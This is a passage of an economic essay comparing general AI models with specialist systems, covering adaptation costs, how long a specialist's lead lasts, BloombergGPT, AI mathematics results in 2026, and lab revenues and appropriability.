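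That is the more favourable result for a new field. If programmers cover the shared cost, a chemistry product only has to cover the cost of its own adaptation. Cash is not an obstacle either, since Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, enough to pay a $0.2 billion adaptation cost more than 650 times. But every smaller field then depends on software revenue continuing to cover the shared cost.

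### How much learning carries over

The example assumes that adapting a general model costs a fifth as much as building a specialist. In effect, it assumes that the general model arrives with 80% of the work done. Other assumptions change the result a great deal, with F still at $10 billion and s at $1 billion:

| Share of the work already done | Adaptation cost | Fields needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
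| 80% | $0.2 billion | 12.5 |
| 50% | $0.5 billion | 20 |
| 20% | $0.8 billion | 50 |
| None | $1 billion | Never |

Some of that work is breadth. For example, the model can answer chemistry questions because its training data included chemistry textbooks. The rest is transfer from training in other fields. Both reduce a, but transfer probably matters more for superhuman performance. Textbooks contain what experts already know, so a model needs something else to surpass those experts.

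Labs have good reason to hope that skills learned in mathematics and code transfer to many other fields, because practice in these two subjects is cheap and almost unlimited. If a model that learns to break a proof into steps and catch its own mistakes also gets better at planning a chemical synthesis, the lab gets some of the model's chemistry training at no extra cost.

Even weak transfer could be worth a lot, because general AI budgets are so much larger than specialist ones. Suppose a dollar of general research improves a model's chemistry by only 1% as much as a dollar spent directly on chemistry. Anthropic's $12 billion a year would then be worth $120 million of direct spending. That exceeds the estimated $80 million cost of a specialist like Hailuo 02, but covers only 12% of the cost of a $1 billion one. Matching the $1 billion specialist through transfer alone would require a transfer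 rate of about 8%. The rate is bound to vary by field, since a model can't learn how a new compound behaves in the liver from mathematics problems, however many it trains on.

The most direct way to measure transfer between fields is to give one of two copies of a model extra training in mathematics, then test both in an unrelated field such as law. Evidence from the market is less direct. In 2025, several developers added safeguards because they worried that their models could help people make biological weapons, an ability no lab was selling. But the models had been trained on a great deal of biology, so the breadth of their training data could explain this ability without any transfer.

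General models have also produced proofs about fluid flow and quantum computing. This suggests that skill carries over between distant parts of mathematics, where the answer is still a proof. It is much weaker evidence that skill carries over to law or medicine.

MiniMax's video models are evidence in the other direction. The company already had language models, yet Hailuo 02 took about 40% of the compute MiniMax used to train the models it released in 2025. What the language models had learned evidently did not let MiniMax train a video model with little compute. MiniMax may have had other reasons to keep the two separate, such as the cost of running them, so this is only one suggestive case. None of these cases isolates the effect of training in mathematics or code on another field, and I would treat the 80% in the example as a guess.

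Coding skill can also help indirectly, because a general model that programs well can write simulations, clean laboratory data, or build most of a specialist system itself. This makes adaptation cheaper, but it also cuts stand-alone costs, since a specialist company can rent the same model. A lab gains an advantage only if it keeps its best model to itself for a while.

### Data of another kind

Transfer is least likely to help where a field's data look nothing like text. A weather forecast starts from a grid of measurements covering the whole atmosphere. With one point every quarter of a degree of latitude and longitude, the grid has about a million points at each height. A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If it used one token per value, temperature at one height would take about a million tokens, and a forecast also needs wind, humidity and pressure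 at many heights.

Molecules cause a different problem. A file describing a protein lists the position of every atom in three dimensions, and rotating the protein changes all those numbers but not the protein itself. Designers can build a specialist system to treat rotated copies as the same protein, while a model that treats the file as text has to learn this from examples.

A general lab can add new components for such data, but it then pays for much of what a specialist would need, and a moves towards s. It can also let the general model run an existing specialist program. The result may be a very good product, but the general model can't be first at the program's own task, because someone had to build the program beforehand. The general model could still be first at a larger task, such as planning a series of experiments around the program's predictions.

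### Data and practice that only one field can use

In fields that do work mainly in text, the largest part of *a* may be people's time. Vipra and Korinek note that fine-tuning usually needs data that someone has labelled, which costs more than ordinary text. The customer often already has this data. A hospital can fine-tune a general model on its own treatment records, so the lab pays very little. If the lab wanted to offer healthcare itself, it would have to buy those records, so Vipra and Korinek think general labs may struggle to replace the companies that hold the data.

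But free data from customers may not be enough for superhuman performance. One hospital's records mostly show what its doctors did, and a model trained to imitate those doctors would be about as good as they are. To surpass them, the model would need feedback on which decisions were right.

Labs can get such feedback from practice environments, in which a model attempts realistic tasks and software scores the results. In mathematics, one proof checker can mark work on almost any theorem. In tax law, experts have to write the cases and decide what counts as a good answer, and little of their work would help train a model in surgery. As labs run out of fields where checking is easy, the adaptation cost for the next field will probably rise. If a rose from $0.2 billion to $0.6 billion in the original example, the break-even number would double to 25 fields. At $0.9 billion, it would be 100.

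Vipra and Korinek list some ways around the shortage of data, including simulation, synthetic data, and self-play, in which a model improves by competing against itself. These replace expensive data with computing power, and general labs have far more of that than anyone else. But some work only in particular fields. Self-play suits chess because the rules determine who won, and drug development has no equivalent.

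### The cost of running a large model

The formula leaves out the cost of inference, which can favour the specialist even when a is well below s. A small system built for one task usually costs less to run than a large general model. If the general model costs c more per request, the extra running cost cancels its initial saving of s − a after (s − a) / c requests. With a saving of $0.8 billion and an extra cost of one cent per request, the two are equal after 80 billion requests.

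Few fields generate that many requests, but recommender systems do. If a service scored 100 posts a day for each of three billion users, and each score counted as a request, it would pass 80 billion requests within seven hours. Even if the extra cost per request were a hundredth of a cent, the general model would lose its advantage in under a month. This helps explain why Meta runs specialist recommenders on such a scale. A general lab could reduce the extra cost by distilling its model into a smaller one for the task, but the result would be close to a specialist.

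Anthropic's cost of serving its present customers seems manageable. Downing's figure implies that it was less than about 18 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, while Epoch AI's estimates imply 60 cents for 2025. The two may use different accounting, so the real fall could be smaller.

Running costs also have more effect on who sells a product than on who first reaches superhuman performance. If a general model cost a cent more per molecule than a specialist, a drug company screening ten million molecules would pay an extra $100,000, a small expense if the general model found a better drug.

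## Deciding when a specialist is worth building

An investor who funds a specialist system is betting that it will outperform general models for long enough to repay its cost. Even a system that is far better than any general model at launch can lose money if general models catch up within a few months.

### How long a lead lasts

Suppose a specialist starts out L times better than the best general model at some task, and general models get r times better at that task each year. If the specialist doesn't improve, its lead lasts T years, where

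T = ln L / ln r

This follows from setting r^T equal to L, since the general model has caught up once it is L times better than it was. "Times better" only makes sense on a scale where ratios are meaningful, such as the number of errors, where a system that is four times better makes a quarter as many.

Suppose the specialist costs $50 million to build, earns $30 million a year while it is ahead, and earns nothing afterwards. With L = 4 and r = 2, it leads for two years and earns $60 million, a profit of $10 million. With r = 4, it leads for one year and loses $20 million. It needs a 20-month lead to recover its cost, so at r = 4 it would have to start about ten times better to break even.

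| Yearly improvement in general models | L = 2 | L = 4 | L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.7 years, $1 million profit | 3.4 years, $53 million profit | 5.7 years, $120 million profit |
| 2 times | 1 year, $20 million loss | 2 years, $10 million profit | 3.3 years, $50 million profit |
| 4 times | 6 months, $35 million loss | 1 year, $20 million loss | 1.7 years, breaks even |
| 11 times | 3 months, $41 million loss | 7 months, $33 million loss | 11.5 months, $21 million loss |

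The last row uses the growth in effective computing that Genewein and colleagues estimate. On that scale, L = 4 means the specialist is as good as a general model with four times the effective computing. Even a specialist that starts a hundred times ahead would lose its lead in just under two years. But the row applies only where more computing makes a general model better at the task.

The example's assumptions favor the specialist in some ways. If L is measured against the general model on sale when work began, and the work takes a year, half of a two-year lead is gone at launch. Income may also fall as the gap narrows. If it fell steadily from $30 million a year to zero over the two years, the specialist would bring in $30 million in total and lose money.

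In other ways the example is too pessimistic. A hospital that has spent months approving a product is unlikely to replace it as soon as a general model matches it. One extra year of sales at $30 million would turn the $20 million loss at r = 4 into a $10 million profit.

The specialist can also keep improving. If it gets 1.5 times better each year while general models get 2 times better, their performance relative to the specialist's rises by a third each year, and its fourfold lead lasts ln 4 / ln (2/1.5), or 4.8 years. Those improvements would be worth up to about $17 million a year. Adapting each new general model as it comes out may be a cheaper way to keep up. If that costs $10 million a year and the adapted version always earns $30 million a year, the company makes $20 million a year for as long as its customers find the adaptation worthwhile. Its product would then be a hybrid and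 count toward the general side.

The same arithmetic affects which kind of system becomes superhuman first. Suppose the best human experts are three times better than today's general model. A specialist with L = 4 would outperform them as soon as it was finished. General models would need about 19 months at r = 2, or between nine and ten months at r = 4. A specialist that took six months to build would be first in either case, but at r = 4 it would lose money, so an investor who wanted a profit wouldn't build it. A general model would then become superhuman first, even though a specialist could have done so sooner. This doesn't apply to public agencies or to companies with a scientific motive, like the one that built AlphaFold.

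### When general processors slowed down

General and specialised computer chips have competed in a similar way. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth, 2021) compares universal processors, which can run any program, with chips designed for a narrow range of calculations. A specialised chip can be much faster at those calculations, but designing and making one cost about $80 million with the best manufacturing technology of 2018. A buyer could instead keep upgrading to the latest universal processor.

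For decades that was usually the better choice. At the peak, universal processors gave 48% more performance per dollar each year. Between 2008 and 2013, the rate was only 8%. Thompson and Spanuth calculate how many specialised chips a project would need before the investment paid off:

| Speed advantage of the specialised chip | Chips needed when universal processors improve 48% a year | Chips needed at 8% a year |
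|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

Their calculation also includes chip prices, but much of the result follows from the lead-time formula. A chip with a twofold advantage stays ahead for 1.8 years at the faster rate and nine years at the slower one.

They also explain why a slowdown in processor improvement can reinforce itself. When processors improve more slowly, people keep their old machines longer, so sales bring in less money to develop the next generation. The cost of a leading-edge factory, including the development of new processes, rose by 13% a year while the chip market grew by 5%. The number of manufacturers with such a factory fell from 25 to 4 in little more than a decade.

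General models still seem to be in the phase of fast improvement. Customers pay for research, research produces better models, and better models attract more customers. If investors or customers stopped covering the rising costs, r would fall and many specialists that are unprofitable today would become worth building. That part of the comparison holds well. Thompson and Spanuth's assumption that specialised chips can use the latest manufacturing methods also carries over, since specialist AI companies can rent new AI chips and copy published research.

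Other parts don't carry over to AI. A universal processor can do any calculation a specialised chip can, only more slowly, whereas a general model may be unable to do a task at any price. Anyone who had applied the formula to AlphaFold using general models' progress on text would have underestimated how long its lead would last. The numbers of chips in the table don't apply either, because a software company can copy a finished system for almost nothing.

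Graphics processors, the best-known specialised chips, also became much less specialised. They were designed to draw images but turned out to suit many other calculations that run in parallel, including training neural networks. Today's general models run largely on their descendants. Investors in a specialist system may therefore do best if the system finds other markets.

### The long argument over specialisation

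In a series of blog posts in 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how advanced AI would develop. Yudkowsky thought a single project might discover a general method of intelligence, use it to improve its own system, and overtake the rest of the world. Hanson thought competence consists mostly of many separate pieces of knowledge and skill. He expected a project that tried to do everything itself to fall behind an economy in which different firms improve different pieces and trade the results.

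Hanson and Yudkowsky were mainly debating how suddenly one project could gain power, but their views also have implications for r. If Hanson is right, general models improve in a field only as fast as somebody does the work that field needs, so a specialist can hold a long lead in a neglected field. If Yudkowsky is right, r can jump in every field at once. Today's AI industry fits neither view well. Several firms compete and buy chips, data and expertise from others, much as Hanson would expect, but each firm's main product is one model that learned law, chemistry and programming by the same method.

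Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, made a more detailed case for specialisation in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that AI would increasingly automate AI research itself, making it cheap to develop a new service for each task. Together, these services could do anything a single superintelligent agent could, including developing more services.

In the investor's terms, Drexler expects the cost of building a specialist to fall. If it fell from $50 million to $1 million, a system earning $30 million a year would recover its cost in 12 days, and almost any lead would be long enough. But automated research would also speed up general models. If r rose from 2 to 4 while the cost of building only halved, a specialist that starts four times better would make a profit of $5 million instead of $10 million. Drexler's services could also share one trained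 model, since his main concern was whether AI would act as a single agent with its own goals. One general model doing thousands of separate jobs under different instructions would be fairly close to his picture, but most of the money would go to general labs.

Goldfeder and colleagues make the most recent version of the case. Besides the arguments about limited resources and negative transfer, they compare AI systems with species and firms. Competition favours an organism that suits its surroundings over one that copes tolerably everywhere, and they expect buyers likewise to pass over AI that is too expensive or too inaccurate for their work. They accept the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that methods using more computing tend to beat methods based on expert knowledge. They think developers will need to know less and less about proteins to build a protein-folding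 system, but that such a system will still gain from being trained only on proteins.

However, the goal they propose partly supports the other side. Their "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" is an AI that can learn to exceed humans at any useful task, and they measure it by how quickly it learns. Fast learning is nearly the same as a low adaptation cost. They also recommend starting from generic knowledge, which a system learns from large amounts of unlabelled data. If one broad model is the best starting point for learning new tasks, its owner can produce specialists more cheaply than a company that starts from scratch.

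Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that the human brain is general, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. These limits are real, but like the "no free lunch" theorem, they matter less to an investor than whether one model can learn the tasks customers pay for.

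In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), Richard Ngo, then a researcher at DeepMind, contrasted two ways of building capable AI. Developers can train a system heavily on the task they want it to do, or train it on other things and rely on it to generalise. Training on the task works when the system can practise it many times. But nobody can give an AI millions of attempts at running a company, because each attempt takes years. For such work, Ngo expected AI to succeed by applying skills it had learned elsewhere, as human chief executives do.

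If so, specialists should do best where practice is easy to get, and general models where it is scarce, but neither prediction is reliable. Scarce practice helps general models only if they can learn the missing skills elsewhere, which is unlikely for much of drug discovery. Easy access to practice may not help specialists for long, since a general lab can add the same practice to its own training. Finance and mathematics provide some evidence on how this works out.

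### BloombergGPT

Bloomberg, the financial data company, had good reasons to build its own language model, since it had been collecting financial documents for forty years and most of its uses for AI were in finance. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with 50 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths), trained on a collection of about 709 billion tokens, 51% of them financial and the rest general. The team built it partly because earlier specialist models had convinced them that general models could not replace specialists. On finance tests, it beat the general models they compared it with, including some larger ones.

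They did not compare it on these tests with GPT-4, which came out in the same month as their paper. A few months later, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) made the comparison. The table gives the results out of 100, alongside those of small models that other researchers had trained for each test. The last row shows the percentage of correct answers. The others show F1, a score that falls both when a system gives wrong answers and when it misses right ones.

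| Test | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether financial news is positive or negative | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment in financial news and microblogs | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Classifying headlines about commodities | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Answering linked questions about company finances | 43 | 76 | 61 |

GPT-4 outscored BloombergGPT on four of the five tests, twice by more than 30 points. Li and colleagues took BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's own paper, so the test conditions may not match exactly, but that is unlikely to explain gaps of this size. They suggest that GPT-4 did better because it was larger. On the one test GPT-4 lost, BloombergGPT itself scored very slightly below GPT-NeoX, an older general model with 20 billion parameters.

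Bloomberg's model therefore never led GPT-4 on most of these tests. It was well ahead of BLOOM, a general model with 176 billion parameters, on the linked questions, but BLOOM was the wrong comparison for an investor. L has to be based on a comparison between the specialist and the general model that customers will be able to use when the specialist is finished.

Much of the data was also not exclusive to Bloomberg. Web pages made up 82% of the financial text, and a general lab could collect many of those pages. News and other documents written by Bloomberg accounted for only 0.7% of all the training data. Private data can protect a specialist only if it is large or important enough to make a difference.

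If building Bloomberg's model was a mistake, it was a cheap one. *FinGPT* (2023) puts the cost of training at $2.67 million, for 650,000 hours of work by AI chips. A model that saved Bloomberg $3 million a year would pay for itself in under 11 months. Bloomberg's model could still have paid for itself, because the company also wanted it for internal jobs that public tests don't cover, such as turning plain English into Bloomberg's own database query language. But *FinGPT* notes that financial markets change quickly and that retraining the model to keep up would add to the cost each time.

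The small models in the last column did much better. They clearly beat GPT-4 on headlines and names, and matched it on sentiment. On another test, identifying relationships between people and companies named in financial filings, a small model scored 56 and GPT-4 scored 47. Most of the small models were existing language models with some extra training, so adapting them cost developers little. But a narrow system can be fragile. The best name-finder used an older statistical method and scored 83 after training on similar documents, but the same method scored only 17 after training on text from a different field.

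None of the systems was superhuman at the harder work. On the linked questions, human experts scored 89 and GPT-4 scored 76. On a related set of single questions, experts scored 91 and the best general model scored 78. By 2023, general models had overtaken an expensive specialist model in finance, but not human professionals.

### Specialists in mathematics

Mathematics should have suited specialist systems, because practice requires few resources and is almost unlimited. In 2024, Google DeepMind tested two such systems on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. People first had to translate the problems into formal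 language, and some solutions took up to three days.

A year later, general models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems in ordinary English and finished within the students' time limit. DeepMind already had the best specialist, but it got its better result from a version of Gemini. Specialists remained competitive. According to Winsome Marketing, Aristotle, a system from the mathematics company Harmonic, also reached gold level in 2025 by working in Lean. But the specialists' clear lead at the Olympiad had lasted no more than a year.

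General models then took a clear lead in research. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that OpenAI described it as a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training for mathematics. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. In October, it released 722 mathematics papers at once, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean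 and that independent mathematicians verified it with several proof-checkers.

The Navier–Stokes system is the hardest of these to classify. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) calls it an internal model much more capable than GPT-6 Astra, but does not call it general-purpose. The announcement mentions record results on the company's benchmarks "including mathematics", which suggests OpenAI was testing it on other subjects too. It is reasonable to count it as general, though OpenAI may have trained it heavily on mathematics.

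The way OpenAI found the proof shows what a specialist company had to compete with. OpenAI began training the model on 28 August and started work on the Millennium problems on 1 September. Different groups of AI agents tried different versions of each problem. When one group unexpectedly solved a simpler problem about fluids without viscosity, the researchers moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and found a proof after 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it. By 21 September the same model had resolved more than 100 other long-standing problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*.

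Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated the cost of the computing at several million dollars. A well-funded mathematics company could afford that, but it could not easily afford to develop the model. OpenAI had the advantage of a shared cost, since its other products helped fund the model's development.

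People still contributed a lot. Both OpenAI's proof and related work by Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster relied heavily on a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed without AI. The method was published, so general models had access to it, as would any specialist system.

### How the mathematics companies have fared

Several start-ups had bet on specialist systems before these results. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) lists Harmonic, Axiom Math, Logical Intelligence and Math Inc. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that Axiom said in March 2026 it had raised $200 million at a valuation of $1.6 billion. Harmonic raised $120 million at $1.45 billion in late 2025. Together, the two rounds would pay for about ten days of Anthropic's research compute at its rate for the first half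 of 2026. Both valuations date from before the Navier–Stokes proof, so investors may value these companies differently now.

Their systems do work. By May 2026, five leading journals had accepted papers containing proofs from Axiom's system, AxiomProver. Ken Ono, Axiom's founding mathematician, told Axios that the system had sometimes solved an open research problem on its own, with a complete, checked proof, in about 24 hours. These are real achievements, but none of the most famous results of 2026 came from a specialist company.

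Axiom's largest projects have instead put known mathematics into a form computers can check. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles, and the Lean version has 43.1 million lines. Nine days later the company released a formal version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry, which Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* calls the largest reusable library of its kind.

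Checking proofs may be a better business than competing to solve famous problems, because general models create demand for it. Roughly 400 of OpenAI's 722 papers came without Lean code, including three that OpenAI has retracted because of a sign error. Xena warns that readers also need to run some tests on AI-written Lean code before relying on it. For instance, someone has to confirm that the statement the computer checked is the theorem the authors meant to prove.

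But general models can write Lean too, as GPT-6 Astra and Claude did for the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs. So a company that sells formal proofs faces the same question about its lead over general models as one that sells discoveries.

Harmonic is moving into larger markets. KSL's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification* reports that in October 2026 the company extended Aristotle from mathematical proofs to checking software and chip designs. An American fusion laboratory said Aristotle had recreated some of its reactor's control software in only four hours, using one research paper and a short prompt. Harmonic can afford a better system if it spreads the cost over more markets. But it also starts to resemble a small general lab, and it now sells to programmers, the customers general labs care about most.

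Investors in these companies had to guess r, and even well-informed people guessed badly. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Skilled forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone, human or AI, would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. An investor who relied on such estimates would have expected a specialist's lead to last for years.

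Mathematics is probably close to the worst case for specialists, because its problems are written in text, practising on them is nearly free, and the labs building general models wanted them to be good at it anyway. Williams raises the possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming. If so, an investor in a field with slow experiments or unusual data should assume a much lower r than the record in mathematics suggests, and a specialist that starts four times better could be well worth building.

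## Comparing what the markets pay for

How quickly general models improve in a field depends partly on how much labs expect to earn there. Labs will tend to put their best researchers on the fields where they expect the most revenue, which may not be the fields where superhuman performance would be most valuable.

### Why a broad market attracts capital

Suppose a drug project has a 10% chance of earning $20 billion in ten years, while a general model will earn $2 billion from thousands of customers in one year. On average, both earn $2 billion. But investors who want a return of 10% a year would pay up to $1.82 billion for the model and only $0.77 billion for the drug, because the drug's earnings would come nine years later. The drug's investors would also have a 90% chance of getting nothing. Funding ten such drugs would lower that chance to 35%, but it wouldn't shorten the wait.

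General labs earn money from new models quickly. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. According to Rijo, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, and about 250 of them brought in at least $10 million. These sales don't depend on any single scientific success.

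The market is less secure than it appears from those numbers. Fried (2026) notes in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion each on average. Many customers pay by usage without a long commitment, so they can leave quickly.

### What the labs earn

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times the $1.16 billion it made in the first half of 2025, according to the company filing cited in Rijo's *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (2026). Its revenue in the third quarter alone was slightly higher than in the whole first half. OpenAI's quarterly revenue reached $10 billion for the first time in the same quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10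 billion* (2026). The table includes further details from 孙's *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (2026), a Chinese summary of press reports and an interview with OpenAI's finance chief.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | about $3.8 billion |
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | about $6.7 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
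| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion (adjusted) |

The two earlier OpenAI figures are calculated from its reported growth rates. OpenAI is a private company, so its numbers come mostly from leaks and interviews.

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) explains that the companies also count sales through cloud providers differently. Anthropic counts everything the customer pays, while OpenAI counts only the share it receives. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through cloud marketplaces. If the cloud companies kept half of the money from such sales, OpenAI's method would reduce Anthropic's third-quarter revenue from $17.0 billion to about $12.7 billion, still more than OpenAI's revenue.

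OpenAI's growth then seems to have stopped. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company's run rate was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier. That was about 20% below the company's expectations, which implies it had expected roughly $62 billion. For comparison, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $67.8 billion a year.

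### What customers buy

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that businesses and consumers each provided about half of third-quarter revenue. Business revenue had doubled since the previous quarter, and consumer revenue had grown by 20%. That means business revenue rose from about $2.5 billion to $5 billion and consumer revenue from about $4.2 billion to $5 billion, so businesses accounted for three-quarters of the growth. OpenAI had nearly 100 million paying users, so consumer revenue averaged roughly $17 a month per paying user.

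Coding has probably driven most of the recent growth, though none of these figures separates it from other work. You and Bye suggest that revenue accelerated because coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, became good enough around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Anthropic's run rate was $9 billion at the end of that year and more than tripled in the next three months. According to 孙, OpenAI has since moved resources to Codex, its coding product, and dropped a video app.

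Much of Anthropic's growth also came from existing customers. Rijo reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which normally means that these customers were spending nine times as much as a year before. Anthropic's customers vary widely, but they may be buying a much narrower range of work.

### From revenue to superhuman performance

Revenue funds research, but many customers gain little from performance above human level. Suppose an insurer pays a person $100 to process a claim. An AI can do it for $5, plus $10 for someone to check the result and $100 to redo the claim if the AI got it wrong. The average cost per claim is then $35 at a 20% error rate and $17 at a 2% error rate. After that, a more intelligent model could save the insurer at most $2 more per claim unless it was also cheaper or made the checking unnecessary.

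However, extreme reliability can be superhuman. If the best claims handlers get 1% of claims wrong and an AI gets 0.1% wrong, the AI is better than the best experts, and the insurer can stop checking its work. On other tasks, performance has no obvious limit. A program that runs twice as fast saves its owner money however good the previous version was, so programmers have a reason to keep paying for better models even after models outperform them.

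The size of the field matters too. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, a 1% increase would bring in about $680 million a year, more than the entire sales of a $500 million field. Even if entering that field were profitable, managers would have good reason to put their best people on coding first. OpenAI's decision to drop its video app looks like such a choice.

Labs may also focus on whatever speeds up their own research. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* predicts that top researchers will increasingly work on skills that help with developing AI, and that for a year or two public models will perform well below their potential at everything else. In Mowshowitz's similar reading of Anthropic's filing, the core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails. If labs follow this plan, specialists in neglected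 fields could have longer leads at first, but those leads could disappear quickly once automated research makes it cheap for labs to enter new fields.

Labs also have motives other than revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic produced mathematical proofs in 2026, although nobody was paying them billions for those proofs. A lab can pursue a hard problem for prestige, or to show how good a new model is.

### Epoch AI's case for ordinary work

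The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all presented scientific progress as one of AI's greatest benefits. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argued that automating ordinary work would be worth far more, using estimates of where US economic growth has come from:

- Labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Research and development paid for by private firms contributed about 0.2 percentage points of that.
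- Public research contributed about as much again, because its benefits spread more widely. Together they explain about a fifth of the growth.
- About half came from giving workers more equipment and other capital. Much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.
- A 1% increase in labour raises output by about 0.6%, roughly five times the effect of a 1% increase in research.

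The US also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. A company that wants to automate the work the economy spends the most on should therefore start with ordinary jobs.

Epoch AI also argued that research jobs are hard to automate completely. It looked at 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that only six of them, and only one of the five most important, need abstract reasoning alone. The others involve work such as handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. Epoch AI expects that by the time AI can do the whole job, it will also be able to do most other jobs. It concluded that labs would earn more from models that do office work than from "Nobel Laureate"-level models that help researchers.

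There are several replies. Research rewards the best ideas, so a model that is often wrong but occasionally brilliant could be useful there long before anyone would trust it with surgery. AI researchers are highly paid and lightly regulated, and AI companies understand AI research better than any other job. Governments may also pay for better chips or weapons to compete with rival countries, regardless of how much those fields contribute to growth. Growth statistics are also a poor measure of what a cure for cancer would be worth to patients.

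Epoch AI anticipated the objection that its figures understate the importance of research. It replied that even if research accounted for all the productivity growth that labour and capital don't explain, a 1% increase in research spending would raise output by about 0.3%, half the effect of a 1% increase in labour. It also doubted that AI research would keep speeding itself up for long, because researchers need computing power for experiments as well as good ideas. If better ideas can only partly replace experiments, a shortage of chips would soon slow research down.

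These estimates help predict where labs will look for revenue, but they are less useful for predicting where AI will first be superhuman, because that only requires outperforming experts at a task, not taking over their whole job. An AI could be the world's best at choosing which molecule to test without being able to run the experiment. The clearest example is mathematics, where general models were proving famous conjectures in 2026 while people still did most ordinary office work. But mathematics requires almost nothing except abstract reasoning, so it is also the kind of research where Epoch AI's argument is weakest.

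### How much of the value the seller keeps

Epoch AI adds that most of the benefit of research goes to people other than the company that paid for it. Economists call the share of value a seller can keep "appropriability". If an AI system creates value V and its owner keeps a share k, the owner earns kV, so the incentive to build the system depends on kV rather than V.

The example below uses made-up shares for three products that are equally valuable to society. Each product comes from a specialist system that cost $1 billion to build.

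| Product | Value created | Share kept | Income | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patented medicine | $10 billion | 30% | $3 billion | $2 billion profit |
| Software subscription | $10 billion | 10% | $1 billion | breaks even |
| Free public forecast | $10 billion | 0% | nothing | $1 billion loss |

A patent stops competitors from selling the same medicine for a number of years, so its owner can charge far more than the medicine costs to make. A public forecast earns nothing directly, and anyone who receives it can pass it on, so a government or another funder usually has to pay. Mathematical proofs have the same problem because nobody can patent a theorem.

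A drug patent covers the medicine, not the AI that found it. If a drug company pays a general lab $1 million for the use of its model and discovers a medicine that earns $3 billion, the lab gets only $1 million. The lab could ask for a royalty, but then it would share the risk of failure. It could also develop medicines itself, but then it would have to pay for clinical trials. A specialist company that owns its drug candidates therefore has a stronger incentive to become superhuman at finding them than a lab that only sells access to a model.

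Subscriptions fall in between. Customers have to keep paying, but competition limits the price. Fried reports that half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, each pay Anthropic $100,000 a year, and that this was less than 0.1% of their total expenses in the third quarter. The small share could mean that spending has a lot of room to grow, as optimists believe, or that Anthropic can keep only a small part of the value it creates.

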